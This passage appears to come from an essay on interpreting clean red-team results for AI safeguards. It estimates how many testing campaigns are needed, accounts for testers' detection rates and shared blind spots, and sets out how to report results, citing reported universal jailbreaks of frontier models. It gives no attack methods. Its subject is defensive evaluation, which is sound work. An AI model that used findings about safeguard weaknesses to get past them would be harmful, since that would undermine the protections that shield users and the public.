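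If no attack in the sample worked, this calculation would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore use the rule of three and do the calculation as if about three had worked. This makes them 95 percent confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, this attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

The $14,200 is a minimum that mostly reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tried, and the true cost of breaking Fable 5 could be far higher. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks and all had failed, the same formula would have doubled the figure. Grok 4.5 has the same minimum for biology, although breaking its chemistry safeguards would cost an estimated $102.

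It could also be lower for an attacker who works differently. At $500 an hour, $14,200 would pay for about 28 hours of an expert's time. The UK institute's experts often broke Sol within hours, though they had privileged access and tested it before OpenAI's repairs. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that its clean results are "not a certificate of safety".

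### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards of two models released six months apart by how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. Even so, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

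Two models are too few to establish a trend. The time also depends on the experts, who may get faster with practice or happen to try the right idea first. We can't simply add GPT-5.6 Sol as a third point, because its published result is for cyberattacks, not biology, and gives no exact time. But hours of expert work are easier to interpret than a pass or fail result, because they show whether safeguards are improving even while every model still fails.

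If safeguards improve, testers need more time to find the remaining weaknesses, but they seem to be getting less. Independent evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before its release and now sometimes have as little as five days, according to an expert quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If one tester needs 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the tester will find none in five 40-hour weeks about 14 percent of the time. With only one week, this rises to 67 percent. Shorter tests can therefore produce more clean results even if the models are no safer.

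### Which results make the news

Clean results that someone later overturns get more attention than those that hold. The Amazon jailbreak led to a government order and was widely reported. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, but Timm and colleagues mention this only briefly because they were mainly comparing newer models. Someone who learned about AI security from the news would probably overestimate how often clean results fail.

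The attention a jailbreak gets is also a poor guide to how serious it is. The US government restricted Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public after the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

Other failures never become public. A criminal who finds a universal jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and a developer can choose which tests to publish. We therefore can't use the cases here to estimate what share of clean results will fail. That would require listing a set of testing campaigns before they started and following all of them, including the ones nobody wrote about.

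## How should the number of campaigns be chosen and a clean result reported?

Much of the dispute over Claude Fable 5 was about what its clean result had meant in the first place. An owner can avoid many such disputes by deciding before the tests what they should show, how many campaigns that will take and what the report will contain. The steps, in order, are to:

1. state the claim and the threat model,
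2. set a starting probability that the system has a flaw,
3. measure the testers' detection probability (q) with planted flaws,
4. estimate how likely the teams are to miss the same flaws,
5. decide how high a chance of a flaw is acceptable at release,
6. calculate the number of campaigns,
7. write down when testing will stop, before it begins.

### The claim and the starting probability

Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples has a rule that customers may not look up each other's addresses. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends turning rules for users into requirements for the system and stating which attackers and assumptions those requirements cover. The retailer can use the earlier testable claim that no team of four with ordinary customer access will extract another customer's address within two weeks.

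The retailer also has to define a successful attack, because a chatbot can invent an address or wrongly claim to have sent one. *GreyZone* (2026), which presents a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, counts a leak only if there is evidence that protected information reached someone who should not have it. The retailer can check every address against its customer records. A sound chatbot will then always pass, so we can use the simpler formula, which assumes no false alarms.

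Four of the retailer's last five releases had a leak of this kind, so the retailer starts by assuming an 80 percent chance that the new release has one too. Five releases are a small sample, and any starting estimate from 60 to 90 percent would be reasonable.

### What the planted flaws show

The retailer next plants five leaks in a copy of the chatbot and gives the copy to four teams like the ones it will hire. The teams have 20 chances in total to find a leak and succeed in 12, so q is about 0.6. The four trial campaigns cost nearly as much as the real test, which may be one reason owners skip this step. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous capabilities, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them.

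It also matters which leaks the teams found. If two or three teams found each leak, their misses look roughly independent. If all four teams found the same three leaks and none found the other two, the total is still 12 of 20, but the teams all seem to miss the same 40 percent of leaks. The retailer would then learn no more from ten clean campaigns than from one.

Five planted leaks are far too few to measure a small blind spot. To show with 95 percent confidence that the blind spot is no more than 1 percent, the retailer would have to plant 299 leaks and have at least one team find each of them. In practice, the retailer has to estimate the blind spot from what the teams have in common. It might guess 1 percent if the teams may attack anything a customer can reach, but 5 percent may be more realistic if they all work only through the chat window.

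### How much risk to accept

Kaur derives the acceptable risk from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a flawed system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a sound one. Releasing is the better choice if

chance of a flaw × cost of a wrong release ≤ chance of no flaw × cost of a needless delay,

which means that the odds of a flaw must be at most 1/L.

Suppose a leak would cost the retailer $1.9 million and a needless delay would cost $100,000. L is then 19, so the odds of a flaw must be at most 1:19, a 5 percent chance. At exactly 5 percent, the expected loss is $95,000 whether the retailer releases the chatbot or delays it.

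The answer depends on whose losses count. If a leak would make the retailer's customers lose another $3.8 million, and the retailer includes that loss, L rises to 57 and the acceptable chance falls to 1.7 percent. Kaur's example is a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds. In the earlier benchmark comparison between one harm rate and half that rate, this regulator would need 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent.

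A limit on the chance of a flaw is less useful for a system that experts nearly always break. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) instead sets a limit on the expected large-scale harm. Red-teamers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer plots how many requests each red-teamer gets fulfilled against the time spent. The developer then adjusts these curves for other obstacles, such as account bans. According to UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the results then go into a model that estimates how much the safeguards would discourage real attackers. This method can show that slowing attacks reduces harm even if every red-teamer eventually succeeds, but it requires assumptions about how many attackers there are and when they give up.

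### Calculating the number

The retailer has to get from odds of 4:1 to odds of 1:19, so the clean results must divide the odds by 4 × 19 = 76. If the campaigns are independent, we need the smallest n for which

0.4<sup>n</sup> ≤ 1/76,

which is 5. With a blind spot b, the left side becomes b + (1 − b) × 0.4<sup>n</sup>.

| Clean campaigns | Chance of a flaw if campaigns are independent | With a 1% blind spot | With a 5% blind spot |
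|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 63% |
| 3 | 20% | 23% | 31% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 7.5% | 19% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 5.3% | 18% |
| 7 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 17% |
| 100 | practically zero | 3.8% | 17% |

A 1 percent blind spot raises the number of clean campaigns needed from five to seven. With a 5 percent blind spot, the chance of a flaw never falls below about 17 percent, however many campaigns are clean, so the retailer needs a different kind of test. Suppose a source code review finds 80 percent of leaks, including 80 percent of those invisible from the chat window. After five clean campaigns through the chat window, one clean review would lower the chance of a flaw from 19 to 4.6 percent.

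We can see which inputs matter most by changing one at a time:

| Change | Independent campaigns needed | Needed with a 1% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 |
| Starting chance of 50% | 4 | 4 |
| Starting chance of 90% | 6 | No number is enough |
| q of 0.8 | 3 | 4 |
| q of 0.3 | 13 | 17 |
| Target of 10% | 4 | 5 |
| Target of 1% | 7 | No number is enough |

The detection probability has the largest effect on the number of campaigns needed, but no number is enough if the blind spot is too large. The retailer can't reach its target if the blind spot is larger than 1/76, or about 1.3 percent. If it counts its customers' losses and lowers the target to 1.7 percent, even the 1 percent blind spot is too large.

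The retailer's estimate of q is also rough. Finding 12 leaks in 20 chances gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 36 to 81 percent, and the true uncertainty is larger because the four teams looked for the same five leaks. The retailer would need ten independent campaigns if q were 36 percent and three if it were 81 percent. Some leaks can also be harder to find than others, even if q averages 0.6. If teams find half of all possible leaks 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent of the time, the retailer needs 11 campaigns instead of five.

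The retailer should sometimes keep testing after reaching the target, because Kaur's rule compares a release with a delay and leaves out the price of another campaign. After five clean independent campaigns, a sixth has a 2.4 percent chance of finding a leak that would cost $1.9 million, so it is worth about $45,000 on average, before subtracting the cost of repairs. If a campaign costs $30,000, the retailer should run the sixth but not a seventh, which would be worth only about $18,000.

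### When to stop

Suppose the retailer settles on seven campaigns, assuming a 1 percent blind spot. Before the first team starts, it should write down the number of campaigns, what counts as a complete campaign and what it will do if a team finds a leak. For AI evaluations, Kaur similarly recommends that developers register the categories of harm, the rates they want to detect, their sampling method and their release criteria.

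If the retailer runs out of money after three clean campaigns, it misleads no one as long as it reports three. Those campaigns are as strong evidence as they would be if it had planned only three, and they leave a 23 percent chance of a flaw. The report becomes misleading if the owner's hopes affect which results are counted.

The retailer can get a clean result even if its chatbot has a leak, either by ending a campaign early when the team seems close to finding it or by testing until enough campaigns in a row come back clean. If the campaigns are independent, five planned campaigns have a 1 percent chance of all missing the leak. If the retailer instead runs up to 20 campaigns, and its repairs never work, the chance of getting five clean results in a row rises to 10 percent.

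Selective publication can make a clean result almost worthless. Suppose the retailer hires five teams and publishes only one report, from a team that found nothing. If the chatbot has a leak, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one team will miss it. Readers who think the retailer hired only that team will lower their estimate of the chance of a leak from 80 to 62 percent. If they knew the retailer would publish any clean report it got and hide the rest, they would lower it only to 79 percent.

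The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, offers some protection against this. Developers who sign must give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, with some exceptions for models no riskier than earlier ones. They can't block publication of the findings for more than 30 working days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example if publishing them would materially increase the risk. An owner who hires testers privately can make a similar promise by announcing each campaign before it starts.

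Some campaigns fail for reasons that have nothing to do with security. *GreyZone* warns that a timeout or an attack that never reached its target does not show that the target resisted attack. If the retailer's test server breaks down on the third day, that campaign is incomplete, even though the team found nothing. The rule for discarding campaigns has to be set before testing starts, or the owner could find a technical fault in every campaign that went badly. Erdem also recommends reporting repeated runs with confidence intervals when the tester is an AI model, because the result of a single run depends so much on luck.

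### After a repair

Suppose the first two campaigns are clean, the third team finds a leak and the retailer repairs it. The first two campaigns missed this leak, but they are still evidence about other leaks in code that hasn't changed. The third campaign is also evidence about other leaks if the team kept looking after its first find and used the full two weeks. The retailer should therefore ask teams to continue after they find a leak, or it will pay for a campaign that provides evidence about only that one.

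None of the three teams has tested the repair. If the retailer puts the chance that the repair failed or opened a new leak at 20 percent, and independent campaigns would find that leak as often as any other, we can treat the old code and the repair separately. The three campaigns have lowered the chance of another leak in the old code from 80 to 20 percent, so the chance of at least one leak in the old code or the repair is 36 percent. Three more clean campaigns would lower this to 3.2 percent, whereas the retailer would need five if it started again from 80 percent.

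If the retailer had instead replaced the language model, it would have to start again, because the old results would be about a different system. The find also gives some evidence of how often the testers catch leaks. Adding one find and two misses to the planted results gives 13 out of 23, or 57 percent, which would raise the number of campaigns in a fresh plan from five to six. Even 57 percent is probably too high, because a leak that all three teams missed would not appear in the figures.

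If a model's risks are unacceptable, the European Commission's code requires the developer to add safeguards and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again before going ahead. Asking the third team to repeat its attack on the repaired chatbot would not by itself meet this requirement.

Repairs to a language model often lower the rate of harmful answers without eliminating them, and showing this reduction takes many tests. Kaur calculates that a developer needs 3,679 prompts on both the old and new versions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The developer needs only 299 prompts, with no harmful answers, to put a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent on the new version's rate. A developer may therefore be able to show that the new version's rate is below a limit without being able to show that the repair lowered it.

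### When a result expires

The retailer updates its chatbot every month. Suppose each update has a 1 percent chance of adding a leak. After seven clean campaigns with a 1 percent blind spot, the first update raises the chance of a flaw from 4.4 to 5.4 percent, which is above the target. One clean campaign on the new version lowers it to 4.5 percent, and another clean campaign after each later update would keep it at about that level. This schedule depends on how often the system changes and how risky the changes are, whereas many security standards set fixed intervals.

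A result can also become outdated even if the system stays the same. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that outside developments, such as new frameworks for AI agents and newly discovered ways around safeguards, can change what users get from a model. If customers can now download an agent that finds leaks the seven teams would have missed, the retailer has to measure q and test again with that agent.

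UK AISI recommends that before releasing a model, a developer plan regular reassessments. Between reassessments, the developer can use continuous testing or a bounty for jailbreaks to detect rising risk, and can improve the safeguards or restrict access if the risk becomes unacceptable. The European Commission's code lists events that should lead to a new report, such as a serious incident, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer or better methods of evaluation. A developer that deliberately makes a change requiring a new report must finish the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or another exception applies.

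### What to report

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting a clean result. Most of them help readers answer one of the first five questions below. The European Commission's code covers many of the same subjects, but in less detail.

| Question | Kaur's template | European Commission's code |
|---|---|---|
| What were the testers looking for? | The category of harm and the threat model | The risks and how the developer identified them |
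| How much testing was there? | The exact number of independent trials and of failures, and whether a trial is a prompt or a campaign | How the developer ran and scored each test, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs |
| Did similar trials count separately? | The correlation between them and the effective number of trials | No specific item |
| Would the testers have found a flaw? | Their success rate against a model known to be unsafe, and against an acceptable one | The methods they used to bring out what the model can do |
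| How much risk remains? | The likelihood ratio, starting odds and relative costs of the two mistakes | Why the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin |
| When does the result expire? | No specific field | Foreseeable conditions under which the risk might no longer be acceptable |

Kaur says that laboratories already have all the data they need to fill in the template. This seems too optimistic for the success rate against acceptable models, which Kaur elsewhere calls hard to measure. Other fields would take only a sentence, yet developers often leave them out. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful answers and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to work out how strongly the trials depended on each other.

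The code is stricter than the template about who does the testing. It requires qualified outside evaluators unless the developer can't find any or the model is no riskier than an earlier one that passed. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the threat model. This is sensible, but without a measured detection probability, readers have to take the developer's word that the testers are good enough. UK AISI also recommends having outsiders collect or check the evidence and sharing the final justification with them.

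American guidance mostly covers other kinds of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that covers only automated benchmarks, though NIST expects to write guidelines for other types later. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announces a second draft, which describes a general four-stage method that organisations adapt to their own goals. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of AI institutes, excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results. These documents therefore offer little help to an owner who wants to know what several clean campaigns prove.

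Developers can report their tests carefully without official guidance. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes software for controlling drones with language models. The software passed all 29 of its attack tests, but its developers state that they wrote the tests themselves and ran them on a simulator, that six of the tests only checked earlier repairs, and that no outside team had attacked the software. They conclude that it worked on "every case we could think to pose" and caution readers against taking this as an assurance of security.

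### A weak report and a better one

The retailer could announce its seven clean campaigns like this:

> Seven independent teams of experts tried to hack our chatbot, and all of them failed. Your address is safe with us.

The first sentence may be true, but readers can't tell whether the teams had two weeks or an afternoon, or whether they would have found a leak if there had been one. The second sentence claims far more than any number of campaigns could show. A better report would be:

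> Between March and July 2026, seven teams of four each spent two weeks trying to make version 4.2 of our chatbot reveal another customer's address. They had the same access as any customer and did not see each other's work. None succeeded. We ran one other campaign, which ended after three days because our server failed, and we have not counted it. We also planted five leaks in a copy of the chatbot and had four similar teams look for them. Each team found three on average. Four of our last five releases had a leak, so we started with an 80 percent chance that this one did. We assumed that all seven teams would miss 1 percent of possible leaks, but we could not measure this. On these assumptions, there is a 4.4 percent chance that the chatbot has a leak. We had set a limit of 5 percent before the tests. If such teams find only 36 percent of leaks, the chance is about 18 percent. If they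 all miss 5 percent of possible leaks, it is about 17 percent. We did not test what someone with a staff account could do. This result applies until we next update the chatbot, and no later than December 2026.

The second report is less reassuring, and some customers may prefer the first. But a reader who thinks 1 percent is too low for the blind spot can replace it with a higher figure and see that the retailer missed its own target. Competitors and attackers can read the report too, so the retailer may want to give some details only to a regulator or an important client.

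### Are the numbers too precise?

One could object that the 4.4 percent figure is misleading because several of its inputs are guesses. The retailer invented the 1 percent blind spot, based the 80 percent on five releases and measured q with five planted leaks. An owner who wants to release on Friday could also choose inputs that give an answer below 5 percent.

The objection holds for the single figure. If the starting chance ranges from 60 to 90 percent, q from 0.36 to 0.81 and the blind spot from zero to 5 percent, the chance of a flaw after seven clean campaigns ranges from almost zero to 45 percent. The retailer should publish that range next to the 4.4 percent and leave out the second decimal place.

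But a judgment made without numbers still rests on assumptions. Someone who feels safe after seven clean campaigns has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the teams are good and don't share a serious blind spot. The European Commission's code allows developers to describe a risk in words such as "moderate". This avoids false precision, but two readers may disagree about what "moderate" means without ever finding out. Once the retailer has written down 1 percent, a critic can ask where that figure came from.

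NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly notes that common ways of analysing benchmark results may depend on unstated assumptions or misjudge uncertainty. In tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks, NIST found that stating the statistical model explicitly could help evaluators measure uncertainty more efficiently. This supports the retailer's calculation only indirectly, because a benchmark provides many answers to compare with a statistical model, whereas seven clean campaigns provide very little data.

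A range can also help the retailer decide what to find out next. If the retailer established that q is 0.6 and the blind spot is 1 percent, the range would narrow to 1.7 to 9.5 percent, even with the same doubt about the starting chance. Since the lower end would justify a release and the upper end would not, the retailer might then look more closely at how similar the new version is to the four that leaked.
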